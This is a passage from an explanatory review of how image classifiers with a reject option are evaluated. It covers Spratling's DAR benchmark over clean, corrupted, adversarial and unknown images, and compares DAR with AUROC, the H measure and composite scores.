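Spratling adapted this measure for a broader benchmark, which the journal *Neural Networks* published in 2025. It reports the detection accuracy rate (DAR), which is 100% minus DER, so that higher is better. The threshold accepts 95% of the clean test images that the classifier labels correctly, and the score is MSP, partly because of Zhu and colleagues' results. The benchmark covers classifiers trained on seven datasets. For CIFAR-10, the test images are as follows:

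| Kind of image | Test images for a CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|
| Clean | The official test set |
| Corrupted | The test set with many types of noise, blur, weather and other damage, at every strength |
| Adversarial | The test set after AutoAttack, under two different limits on the change |
| Novel classes | Textures, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-100 |
| Unrecognisable | Phase-scrambled images, shuffled pixels, random blobs and random pixels |

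AutoAttack combines several attacks, some of which use the network's gradients and others only its outputs. Two limits are set on how much an attack can change an image. One allows each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its range, and the other restricts the overall size of the change.

Zhu and colleagues averaged over test sets. Spratling objects that anyone can add more sets of unknown classes, which would shift the average towards systems that reject well. The benchmark instead computes one DAR for each of the five kinds of image and averages them.

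The ten-image example has only two kinds of image. The classifier labels images 1, 2, 5 and 7 correctly. To accept at least 95% of four images, the system has to accept all four, so the threshold is 0.60. Of the six known images, it then makes the right decision on five:

- It accepts images 1, 2, 5 and 7, whose labels are right.
- It rejects image 9, whose label is wrong.
- It accepts image 4, whose label is also wrong, and this is its one mistake.

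It rejects two of the four unknown images (8 and 10) and accepts the other two (3 and 6). DAR is therefore 5/6, or 83%, on the known images and 2/4, or 50%, on the unknown ones. The mean of the two figures is 67%. Pooling all ten images would give 7/10, or 70%, which is higher because there are more known images than unknown ones.

Existing measures from research on attacks allow for rejection, but Spratling found them unsuitable for this purpose. One is the error rate among accepted images only, so it is undefined for a system that correctly rejects a whole set of unknown objects. Another counts an attacked image as a success if the system labels it correctly or rejects it. A system can do well on that measure by rejecting nearly all attacked images, including those its classifier would have labelled correctly. DAR counts rejecting an attacked image as correct only if the attack has changed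 the classifier's label to a wrong one.

### Five ways to train the same network

Spratling first trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in five ways. The baseline used only small shifts and mirror images of the training pictures. The second added random noise to the pictures. Adversarial training replaced them with attacked versions. PixMix blended them with altered copies and with fractals, and RegMixup was a variant of Mixup. The table gives DAR in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

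| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Novel classes | Unrecognisable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.20 | 80.92 | 3.57 | 74.61 | 62.62 | 62.98 |
| Noise | 89.24 | 84.94 | 29.60 | 51.93 | 56.28 | 62.40 |
| Adversarial | 85.50 | 80.26 | 68.55 | 49.76 | 13.31 | 59.48 |
| PixMix | 92.91 | 85.36 | 5.59 | 87.98 | 99.73 | 74.31 |
| RegMixup | 93.26 | 82.16 | 14.77 | 69.41 | 89.99 | 69.92 |

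Adversarial training and PixMix have opposite weaknesses. The adversarially trained network handled 68.55% of the attacked images correctly, but the system accepted nearly 87% of the unrecognisable images and labelled them as objects. With PixMix, the system rejected almost every unrecognisable image but handled only 5.59% of the attacked images correctly. Papers on adversarial training seldom test on unrecognisable images, so they would not reveal its weakness on them. Zhu and colleagues had found a similar effect on ImageNet, where weak adversarial training made little difference but a stronger version raised MSP's DER99 by 15 points.

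PixMix has the best mean by a clear margin. The order of the bottom three is less certain, because their means are within four points of each other and the baseline's mean had a standard deviation of about three points over three runs.

Accuracy and DAR together show how much of a system's score on the attacked images came from correct labels and how much from rejecting wrong ones. The RegMixup network labelled none of the images correctly, so all of its 14.77% DAR came from rejections. The adversarially trained network labelled about 54% correctly, and the rest of its 68.55% DAR came from rejections. AutoAttack was designed to change a classifier's label, not to get past a rejection threshold, so an attacker who knew the threshold could probably lower both networks' DAR further.

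The benchmark needs its rule for setting the threshold, which requires a system to accept 95% of the correctly labelled clean images. Without this rule, a useless system that used the baseline network but rejected every image would have a mean DAR of 66.2%, higher than the real system's 62.98%. Rejecting an image counts as correct whenever the network is wrong about it, which happens on 5.5% of clean images, 25.4% of corrupted ones and practically all the others.

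### Why is DAR so much lower than AUROC?

The baseline network had an AUROC of 91.6 on Textures, 96.0 on SVHN and 89.1 on CIFAR-100, but its DAR on the three sets together was 74.61%. Spratling attributes such differences to using one threshold for all kinds of image, and says the usual metrics grossly overestimate performance in the real world.

The two numbers are consistent, because AUROC covers all thresholds and DAR only one. If the scores of known and unknown images follow bell curves with the same spread, and AUROC is 92, a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images rejects only about 63% of the unknown ones. By that standard, 74.61% is rather good. Spratling's complaint is fair to the extent that readers take an AUROC of 92 to mean that a system catches 92% of unknown objects.

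The pooled figure also depends on the sizes of the three sets. Spratling describes the sets within each kind as similar in size, but the full SVHN test set has about 26,000 images of house numbers and the CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000 images. If the benchmark used both in full, SVHN counts for much more than CIFAR-100, whose images are harder to reject.

### DAR and the robustness gap

On known classes, DAR is often higher than accuracy because it counts a misclassified image as a correct decision if the image is rejected. This can change how much corruption seems to harm a classifier's performance. The next table compares the two measures on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with the robustness gaps in percentage points.

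| Training | Accuracy, corrupted | DAR, corrupted | Gap in accuracy | Gap in DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.6% | 80.9% | 19.9 | 12.3 |
| Noise | 82.3% | 84.9% | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Adversarial | 75.7% | 80.3% | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| PixMix | 88.3% | 85.4% | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| RegMixup | 80.4% | 82.2% | 14.2 | 11.1 |

PixMix has the smallest gap in accuracy but only the third-smallest gap in DAR. Its DAR on corrupted images is lower than its accuracy because the system rejected more right answers than wrong ones. The baseline system rejected more wrong answers than right ones, and rejection hides more than a third of its loss of accuracy. For someone who needs corrupted photographs labelled, PixMix is much better than the baseline, with a lead of nearly 14 points in accuracy, but its lead in DAR is only 4.4 points.

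### Models from a robustness leaderboard

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy on either attacked or corrupted images. In November 2024, Spratling downloaded some of its highest-ranked models and tested them on all five kinds of test data. The table gives DAR for seven of these models. "Attacks (pixel)" marks models trained against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, and "attacks (total)" marks those trained against attacks with a limit on the overall change.

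| Model | Trained to resist | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Novel classes | Unrecognisable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Attacks (total) | 93.53 | 88.70 | 82.80 | 73.49 | 48.53 | 77.41 |
| WideResNet-18-2 | Corruptions | 94.16 | 86.63 | 40.76 | 71.32 | 68.59 | 72.29 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Attacks (pixel) | 92.04 | 86.72 | 86.36 | 59.26 | 21.21 | 69.12 |
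| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | | | |
| XCiT-L12 | Attacks (pixel) | 75.95 | 72.25 | 58.85 | 34.18 | 60.11 | 60.27 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Attacks (pixel) | 80.38 | 72.74 | 63.99 | 42.86 | 5.94 | 53.18 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | | |
| ConvNeXt-L | Attacks (pixel) | 79.80 | 79.26 | 76.10 | 46.70 | 98.98 | 76.17 |
| DeiT-Base | Corruptions | 85.75 | 74.69 | 32.10 | 46.50 | 99.61 | 67.73 |

The best mean on CIFAR-10 was 77.41%, only three points above that of a much smaller model, a ResNet-18 trained with PixMix. On CIFAR-100, the PixMix ResNet-18 had a mean of 64.60%, higher than that of any model Spratling took from RobustBench. XCiT-L12 had the best mean of those models but was ninth on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard for pixel-limited attacks. The model at the top of that leaderboard accepted about 94% of the unrecognisable images.

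Spratling concludes that every model tested does badly on at least one kind of image, and that even the best would make the right decision on only about 77% of the images it might be given in use. An attacker could exploit the weak spot with a simple method, such as submitting random noise. Much of the work on resisting attacks may therefore have been wasted, and Spratling asks reviewers and editors to insist on broader tests.

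The low scores on particular kinds of image are good evidence that narrow tests miss large weaknesses. The 77% figure is harder to interpret, because it would predict a system's performance only if each of the five kinds made up a fifth of the images it received. Most systems receive far fewer attacked and meaningless images than that. Some errors also do more harm than others. Labelling a meaningless picture "truck" may do no damage in a photo library, while an attack that gets a banned picture past a filter defeats the filter's purpose. On ImageNet, some of the low scores for novel classes probably come from flawed test sets, because about a quarter of the Textures images that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected showed an object from a known class.

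In Spratling's CIFAR-10 tests, models trained against attacks with a limit on the total change rejected unknown images better than those trained against pixel-limited attacks. Training on more varied attacks might therefore help, although the models also differ in other ways. Spratling also suggests using one network to reject images and a second, attack-resistant one to label the rest. *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* (Spratling and Schütt, 2025) reports a training loss that improves on cross-entropy in both rejecting unknown classes and resisting attacks, so a gain in one need not mean a loss in the other.

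### Two classifiers in the wrong order

DAR can also rank two classifiers in an order that few users would agree with. Suppose that classifier A is 95% accurate but the system accepts all its errors, while classifier B is only 50% accurate but the system rejects all its errors. In both cases, the system accepts 95% of the correct answers, as the benchmark requires. For 400 clean images, the results are:

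| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, label right | 361 | 190 |
| Rejected, label right | 19 | 10 |
| Accepted, label wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Rejected, label wrong | 0 | 200 |
| **DAR** | **90.25%** | **97.5%** |

B has the higher DAR, although A's user gets 361 correct labels and B's user gets 190. Half of B's images count as successes because the classifier failed on them and the system detected the failure.

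B is still the better choice for someone who considers undetected errors far worse than rejections. If an undetected error has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of ρ, A's total penalty is 20 + 19ρ and B's is 210ρ. B's total is lower only if ρ is below about 0.105, which means an undetected error would have to be nearly ten times as bad as a rejection.

AUGRC puts the two in the opposite order. If A's errors have scores like those of its accepted correct answers, AUROC_f is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and the formula that Traub and colleagues derived gives

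$$\text{AUGRC}_A = 0.525 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.05^2 = 0.026$$

A lower AUGRC is better, and A's would be only 0.049 even if all its errors scored higher than all its correct answers. B's is at least 0.125, the lowest possible value for a classifier with 50% accuracy. B's AUGRC is 0.1375 if the correct answers that the system rejects score lower than all the errors.

A smaller change to the ten-image example shows the same problem. At the threshold of 0.60, the system rejects image 9, which the classifier mislabeled. If a better classifier gave that image the right label with the same score, the system would still reject it and the user would see no difference. But the rejection would count as a mistake, and DAR on the known images would fall from 5/6 to 4/6.

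### The measure's original purpose

DAR is older than either of these studies. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, defined the same quantity under the name "classification quality". They wanted to compare ways of rejecting images for a single classifier, and it works well for that purpose.

The costs show why. Let E be a classifier's plain error rate, and suppose that a rejection costs half as much as an undetected error. The average cost per image is then

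$$\text{cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{DER} + E)$$

When two scores are applied to the same classifier, E is the same, so the score with the lower DER also has the lower cost. (Condessa and colleagues show that with any other cost of rejection, the comparison also depends on how many images each score rejects.) Two classifiers can differ in E, which DER does not include, so the one with the lower DER can have the higher cost. For example, A has a DER of 9.75% and an error rate of 5%, which gives a cost of 0.074, while B has a lower DER of 2.5% but an error rate of 50%, which gives a cost of 0.263.

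*Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015) calls a system with a classification quality of Q equivalent, in terms of correct decisions, to a classifier that never rejects and has an accuracy of Q. This equivalence does not extend to the number of correct labels. B makes as many correct decisions as a classifier that never rejects and has 97.5% accuracy, but B correctly labels 190 of the 400 images, while that classifier would correctly label 390.

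The objection does not apply to novel and unrecognisable images. Every classifier has an error rate of 100% on them, so DAR is the share rejected and a higher DAR is always better. The objection also does little to weaken Zhu and colleagues' main finding about MSP, because that finding compares scores on the same classifier. It matters most when Spratling's benchmark compares different classifiers on clean, corrupted and attacked images.

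### Reporting accuracy beside DAR

An evaluator can repair much of this by reporting plain accuracy beside DAR. The benchmark accepts 95% of the correctly labelled clean images by design, so the two figures are enough to recover everything that happened on the clean set. The share of correct labels the user receives is 0.95 times the accuracy, and the share of undetected errors is

$$1 - \text{DAR} - 0.05 \times \text{accuracy}$$

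For A, this gives 1 − 0.9025 − 0.0475 = 5%, and for B it gives 0%. Applied to Spratling's results for real networks, the calculation adds useful detail:

| Network | Accuracy | DAR, clean | Correct labels received | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 94.5% | 93.2% | 89.7% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.9% | 85.5% | 79.7% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 76.7% | 81.7% | 72.8% | 14.5% |

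The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and the CIFAR-100 baseline differ by less than four points in DAR, but by nearly seven points in the share of correct labels that a user receives.

On corrupted and attacked images, accuracy and DAR are not enough, because they don't determine what share of right answers the system accepts. Suppose two systems each receive 100 blurred images and each classifier labels 60 correctly. The first system accepts 50 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the second accepts 35 right answers and five wrong ones. Both have an accuracy of 60% and a DAR of 70%, but 29% of the labels the first system accepts are wrong, compared with 12.5% for the second.

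The missing figure is the share of images accepted, 70% for the first system and 40% for the second. With all three, a reader can work out the rest:

$$\text{accepted with a right label} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share accepted} + \text{DAR} + \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

For the first system, this is (0.70 + 0.70 + 0.60 − 1)/2 = 0.50, as it should be. Condessa and colleagues proved an equivalent result that uses accuracy on accepted images instead of plain accuracy. Spratling gives both accuracy and DAR for the five training methods but only DAR for the RobustBench models, so readers cannot tell how many of those models' correct decisions on known classes were labels and how many were rejections.

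## Does the ranking of classifiers survive a change of threshold, weights or test mix?

Spratling's mean DAR weights the five kinds of image equally and penalises the rejection of a correctly labelled image as much as an undetected error. Few people who run a classifier would choose those weights for their own images. The choice would matter little if other thresholds, weights and mixtures of images produced the same ranking.

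### The expected cost of a deployed system

For each kind of image $k$, let $\pi_k$ be its share of the images a system receives. Let $e_k$ be the share of those images that the system accepts with a wrong label, and $r_k$ the share it rejects. If the two outcomes cost $c^{\text{err}}_k$ and $c^{\text{rej}}_k$, then

$$\text{expected cost per image} = \sum_k \pi_k \left(c^{\text{err}}_k\, e_k + c^{\text{rej}}_k\, r_k\right)$$

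The cost of rejecting an unknown-class image is usually zero. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, use a similar formula for one group of known images and one group of unknown images. They allow a nonzero cost even for correct rejections, which makes sense if a person has to look at every rejected image.

Here are two invented systems:

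| System | Known images, undetected errors | Known images rejected | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Y | 2% | 20% | 15% |

Suppose an undetected error carries a penalty of 1 and rejecting a known image a penalty of 0.2. If 2% of the images are unknown, the average penalty per image is 0.98 × (0.03 + 0.02) + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.057 for X and 0.062 for Y. If 20% are unknown, it is 0.120 for X and 0.078 for Y. The ranking reverses at an unknown share of just under 4%.

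A metric that adds up errors has to fix these shares and costs, explicitly or implicitly. Plain accuracy on clean images sets the clean share to 1, allows no rejections and gives every wrong label the same cost. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that choosing a classifier by accuracy in criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

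One system is at least as good as another under every test mix and every set of weights only if none of its error rates is higher. If even one is higher, a user who cares almost entirely about that error should prefer the other system. Such clear winners are rare. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier with the best ROC curve throughout. Spratling compares five ways of training a CIFAR-10 network, and in none of the ten possible pairs does one method have an equal or higher DAR on all five kinds of image. PixMix comes closest, with a lower DAR than the baseline only on clean images, by 0.29 points.

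### Changing the threshold or the score

Spratling repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with a threshold that accepts 99% of the correctly labelled clean images instead of 95%, and with other confidence scores in place of MSP. The table gives the mean DAR and rank of each training method.

| Training | MSP, 95% accepted | MSP, 99% accepted | Energy, 95% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 74.31 (1st) | 71.20 (1st) | 73.47 (1st) |
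| RegMixup | 69.92 (2nd) | 56.31 (2nd) | 65.19 (3rd) |
| Baseline | 62.98 (3rd) | 48.06 (5th) | 66.71 (2nd) |
| Noise | 62.40 (4th) | 50.91 (3rd) | 63.71 (4th) |
| Adversarial | 59.48 (5th) | 48.10 (4th) | 56.17 (5th) |

Accepting 99% requires a lower threshold, which lets through more unknown images. The baseline's DAR fell from 74.61 to 38.97 on novel classes and from 62.62 to 26.63 on unrecognisable images, while its DAR on clean images rose by only 1.5 points. The noise-trained network lost less and overtook the baseline. The baseline and the adversarially trained network are practically tied at 99%.

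The baseline and RegMixup swap places in the ranking when the energy score is used. The difference between them is 1.5 points, while their standard deviations over three training runs are about 4.6 and 2.2 points, so the swap could be due to chance. They also swap places when using GEN, with a difference of 0.3 points, but not when using the maximum logit.

Spratling concludes that the rankings are similar whichever threshold or score the benchmark uses. PixMix does rank first in all these tests on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-100 only the last two methods ever change places. But the CIFAR-10 results do not support a firm order below first place.

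### Changing the weights

Spratling publishes the DAR for each kind of image, so anyone can recalculate the means with different weights. One pair of CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench shows how much the weights can matter. MeanSparse, which developers trained to resist pixel-limited attacks, has a mean of 69.54. WideResNet-18-2, trained to resist corruptions, has a mean of 72.29. Leaving out the unrecognisable images reverses their order:

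$$\text{MeanSparse: } \frac{92.06+86.71+86.43+60.10}{4} = 81.3$$

$$\text{WideResNet-18-2: } \frac{94.16+86.63+40.76+71.32}{4} = 73.2$$

On unrecognisable images, MeanSparse scores 22.42 and WideResNet-18-2 scores 68.59. If these images have weight $w$ and the other four kinds share the rest equally, the two models tie when

$$22.42\,w + 81.33\,(1-w) = 68.59\,w + 73.22\,(1-w)$$

which gives $w = 0.15$. MeanSparse is ahead below 15% and WideResNet-18-2 above it. The benchmark's weight is 20%, so a modest change is enough to reverse the order.

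The next table shows the same recalculation for the six CIFAR-100 models.

| Model | Trained to resist | Mean of five kinds | Recalculated without unrecognisable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-L12 | Attacks | 60.27 (1st) | 60.3 (3rd) |
| ResNet-18 | Corruptions | 59.42 (2nd) | 56.1 (5th) |
| WideResNet-18-2 | Corruptions | 57.35 (3rd) | 59.0 (4th) |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Attacks | 53.92 (4th) | 65.4 (1st) |
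| WideResNet-70-16 | Attacks | 53.18 (5th) | 65.0 (2nd) |
| ResNeXt-29 | Corruptions | 47.16 (6th) | 51.8 (6th) |

XCiT-L12 ranks first because of the unrecognisable images, and WideResNet-28-10 overtakes it once the weight of those images falls below 9%. The best CIFAR-10 model still ranks first without them, and the four ImageNet models keep their order, although the leader's margin among them shrinks from 0.7 points to 0.02.

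Weights can also reflect how a classifier will be used. Suppose a photo library receives 80% clean images, 15% corrupted images and 5% images from novel classes, while a content filter receives 40% clean, 10% corrupted, 40% attacked and 10% novel. Both mixtures are invented, but the means recalculated with them use Spratling's results for MSP at 95%.

| Training | Equal weights | Photo library | Content filter |
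|---|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 74.3 | 91.5 | 56.7 |
| RegMixup | 69.9 | 90.4 | 58.4 |
| Baseline | 63.0 | 90.4 | 54.3 |
| Noise | 62.4 | 86.7 | 61.2 |
| Adversarial | 59.5 | 82.9 | 74.6 |

Adversarial training ranks last for the photo library and first for the filter, where it leads by more than 13 points. For the library, the baseline is only about a point behind PixMix, so the 11-point gap under equal weights would overstate PixMix's benefit to the library's owner.

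### Changing the mix of known and unknown images

AUPR, the F-measure and any version of AURC computed on a mixed test set change with the ratio of known to unknown images. They depend on precision or selective risk, which divide by the number of accepted images, known and unknown together. AUROC, FPR95 and the OSCR curve do not change with this ratio, because they use rates calculated separately for known and unknown images.

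The ratio of unknown to known images in the test can change the ranking of classifiers as well as their scores. Suppose system P accepts 95 of 100 known images, labels 85 of them correctly, and accepts 40% of unknown images. System Q accepts 75 known images, labels 70 correctly, and accepts 5% of unknown ones. With 20 unknown images in the test, P has the higher F-measure, 0.84 against 0.80. With 200, Q has the higher F-measure, 0.76 against 0.62.

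A metric that ignores the ratio of known to unknown images gives a more stable ranking, but how well a classifier serves the user still depends on that ratio. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, give an example from fraud detection that also applies to images. Suppose a system rejects 99% of unknown images and accepts 99% of known ones, and one image in 1,000 is unknown. Out of 100,000 images, it rejects 99 of the 100 unknown ones and 999 of the 99,900 known ones. About 91% of the rejected images are therefore known ones, so a biologist checking them for new species would mostly see known species.

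*SCOD* (2024) proposes a weighted sum of the selective risk on known images and the false positive rate. It counts as an advantage that this measure doesn't depend on the share of unknown images, because that share is not known and often changes. However, a user who wants to minimise the expected loss still has to consider the share when choosing the weights. *Augmenting Softmax Information*, which introduced SIRC, points out that a developer can decide how bad each error is but can't control the share of unknown images and usually knows little about it. The paper found that the relative performance of detectors varied with how bad each error was taken to be, the share of unknown images and their source.

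Changing the test mix can change which classifier has the higher AUROC. In the OpenOOD results for ImageNet, MSP's AUROC was about five points higher than KNN's on near-OOD sets and about five points lower on far-OOD sets. When AUROC is recalculated for a mixture of the two groups, MSP scores higher if more than about half of the OOD images are near-OOD, and KNN scores higher otherwise.

An operator can watch for changes in the mix of known and unknown images. In *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2020) simulated a stream of 4,000 images. Unknown images made up 1% of the first half and between 2% and 25% of the second. Because no labels are available in operation, their methods compare the distribution of confidence scores in each batch of 100 images with the distribution seen earlier. This detected the change much better than tracking the average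 MSP. When a change is detected, the threshold or choice of classifier may be out of date, but the methods do not identify which classifier would now be best.

### Does AUROC apply the same costs to every classifier?

Hand argues that AUROC amounts to using a different set of misclassification costs for each classifier, which is a more fundamental objection than that it averages over impractical thresholds.

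The argument concerns any two classes, which here can be known and unknown. If accepting an unknown image costs $c_{\text{out}}$ and rejecting a known one costs $c_{\text{in}}$, the expected cost at threshold $\lambda$ is

$$c_{\text{out}}\,\pi_{\text{out}}\,\text{FPR}(\lambda) + c_{\text{in}}\,\pi_{\text{in}}\,\big(1-\text{TPR}(\lambda)\big)$$

The best threshold is the score at which the two possible mistakes have equal expected costs. At that score, the probability that an image is known equals

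$$\frac{c_{\text{out}}}{c_{\text{out}}+c_{\text{in}}}$$

If accepting an unknown image is nine times as bad as rejecting a known one, the best threshold is the score at which an image has a 90% chance of being known. The best threshold therefore depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

Someone who is unsure of the costs could average the lowest achievable cost over many cost ratios, giving more weight to the more likely ones. Hand proves that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, but one that weights each threshold by how many test images have that score. If detector A scores half of all images near the 90% level and detector B scores only a tenth of them there, then cost ratios near nine to one get about half the weight for A and a tenth for B. But how bad a mistake is depends on the problem, not on which detector makes it. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height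 in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. By default, the weights are highest when the two mistakes are equally bad and fall towards zero at the extremes. Anyone who knows more about the costs can use other weights, though Hand recommends also reporting the default version. Unlike AUROC, the H measure depends on the shares of the two classes, because expected cost depends on them.

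The main reply came from Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They do not dispute Hand's derivation, but they reject its assumption that users always pick the best threshold for their costs. A threshold that was best on validation data may be a poor one on the test data. They suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen test image, and that all cost ratios are equally likely. With equal numbers of known and unknown images and an average cost of 1 per mistake, the expected cost is then

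$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\text{AUROC})$$

The distribution of costs is now the same for every classifier, and a higher AUROC always means a lower expected cost. An AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to an expected cost of 0.35, and an AUROC of 0.9 to 0.30.

This makes AUROC consistent, but it assumes a user who chooses a threshold without considering costs. Even a perfect detector has an expected cost of 0.25 under this assumption. Real users fall between this user and Hand's, who always chooses the best threshold. For those who want to assume the best thresholds, Flach and colleagues recommend plotting the lowest cost for each combination of class shares and cost ratio, and taking the area under that curve.

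The exchange did not settle whether AUROC can be treated as a measure of how costly a system's decisions will be. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) repeats that the distribution of costs must be the same for all classifiers applied to a problem. Both sides can accept AUROC as the probability that a known image scores higher than an unknown one, which Flach and colleagues call an undoubtedly coherent reading.

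In a more recent compromise, Flores and colleagues regard AUROC as suitable when a user has to select a fixed number of cases but does not yet know how many, as when allocating hospital beds. When each case can be decided separately, they recommend averaging the cost over only the cost ratios that experts find plausible. Their method treats the score as a probability, but MSP is not the probability that an image shows a known class. An evaluator would first have to convert it using examples of unknown images, which may not resemble those that arrive later.

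### Composite scores over many qualities

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) combine nine measurements of 326 ImageNet models. Three are accuracy on adversarially attacked, corrupted and restyled images, each divided by clean accuracy. The other six are clean accuracy, calibration error, balance between classes, reliance on the object instead of the background, reliance on shape instead of texture, and the number of parameters, a proxy for the computation required.

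These have different units, so the researchers express each one as a distance from the average model. If $s_i$ is a model's result on quality $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation over the models (leaving out the top and bottom 10%), the QUBA score is

$$\text{QUBA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

with the sign reversed for calibration error and the number of parameters. A score of 1 means that the model is on average one standard deviation better than the typical model. Hesse and colleagues prefer this to averaging ranks, because ranks hide the size of differences and change whenever someone adds a model.

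By default, the three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, reliance on the object and on shape have 1/2 each, and the other four qualities have 1 each. The weights add up to 6, so the number of parameters makes up a sixth of the score and resistance to corruption an eighteenth. Few users would weight a model's size three times as heavily as its ability to recognise blurred images. The weight on size helps explain why a large CLIP model with 427 million parameters ranks 243rd, although it does very well on re-styled images. The model also has a high calibration error. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each quality counts, because a small difference matters more on a quality where most models are alike.

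To test the score's stability, Hesse and colleagues recalculated the means and standard deviations five times from random samples of 100 models. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.97, so they depend little on the sample of models. To test the weights, they doubled the weight of one quality or group of qualities at a time. The top five models stayed much the same when the extra weight went to accuracy, robustness, calibration, or reliance on objects and shape. When it went to class balance, one family of models, Hiera, took most of the top places.

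QUBA's ranking is probably more stable than those from Spratling's benchmark because most of the qualities it measures improve together. Hesse and colleagues found few trade-offs between them, and the weights hardly matter when a model is better on nearly everything. Spratling's networks often do better on attacked images but worse on images of unknown classes, so their order depends on the weights. QUBA leaves out rejection of unknown classes because the result would depend on the choice of detector. Its stability is therefore not evidence about the trade-off that caused most of the reversals above.

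### Reporting a profile or the worst result

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by publishing the separate results, as Spratling does alongside the mean. Users can then weight the results by how often they expect each kind of image and how serious each error is. But separate results don't always show which classifier is best, and Hand and colleagues warn that simple rules for comparing them can produce cycles. Suppose three classifiers rank A, B, C on clean images, B, C, A on blurred images and C, A, B on images of unknown classes. A beats B on two of the three kinds, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting wins between pairs gives no overall winner.

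Another option is to rank systems by their worst result. Whatever weights a user chooses, the weighted mean can never be lower than the worst component, so this figure is a guarantee for every mixture of the tested kinds. It suits a system with an attacker who can choose which kind of image to submit. It also gives a very different ranking of the CIFAR-10 training methods:

| Training | Mean DAR | Worst DAR | Worst kind of image |
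|---|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 74.31 (1st) | 5.59 (4th) | Adversarial |
| RegMixup | 69.92 (2nd) | 14.77 (2nd) | Adversarial |
| Baseline | 62.98 (3rd) | 3.57 (5th) | Adversarial |
| Noise | 62.40 (4th) | 29.60 (1st) | Adversarial |
| Adversarial | 59.48 (5th) | 13.31 (3rd) | Unrecognisable |

Noise training also has the best worst-case result on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 with the 99% threshold. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of image in the test, and adding a stronger attack could change the ranking. Ranking by the worst result also leaves out all the other results, so a photo library that never faces an attacker would gain nothing from choosing noise training over PixMix.

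Users who know their minimum requirements can rank systems without putting a price on each error. Franc and colleagues suggest this because costs are hard to set when they have different units. Their user states the smallest acceptable share of known images accepted and the largest acceptable share of unknown ones, then chooses the system with the lowest selective risk on known images among those that meet both limits. In an artificial example, the system has to accept at least 70% of known images and at most 20% of unknown ones:

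| Method | AUROC | Area under the OSCR curve | Selective risk within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.82 | 15.7% |
| B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 14.3% |
| C | 0.76 | 0.86 | Cannot meet them |

AUROC and OSCR rank the three methods in opposite orders, and neither puts B first, although B is the best choice for this user. Different limits could favour another method. Limits of this kind do not depend on the share of unknown images, but a user who knows that share can set a minimum precision instead.

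If a user can only roughly estimate the share of each kind of image, an evaluator can check whether the ranking holds over the whole range. A weighted mean changes linearly as one weight changes, so checking the two ends is enough. If the user expects unrecognisable images to make up between 0% and 10% of the total, with the other four kinds equally common, MeanSparse has a higher DAR than WideResNet-18-2 throughout. XCiT-L12 and WideResNet-28-10 change order at 9%, so the user cannot choose between them on this basis.
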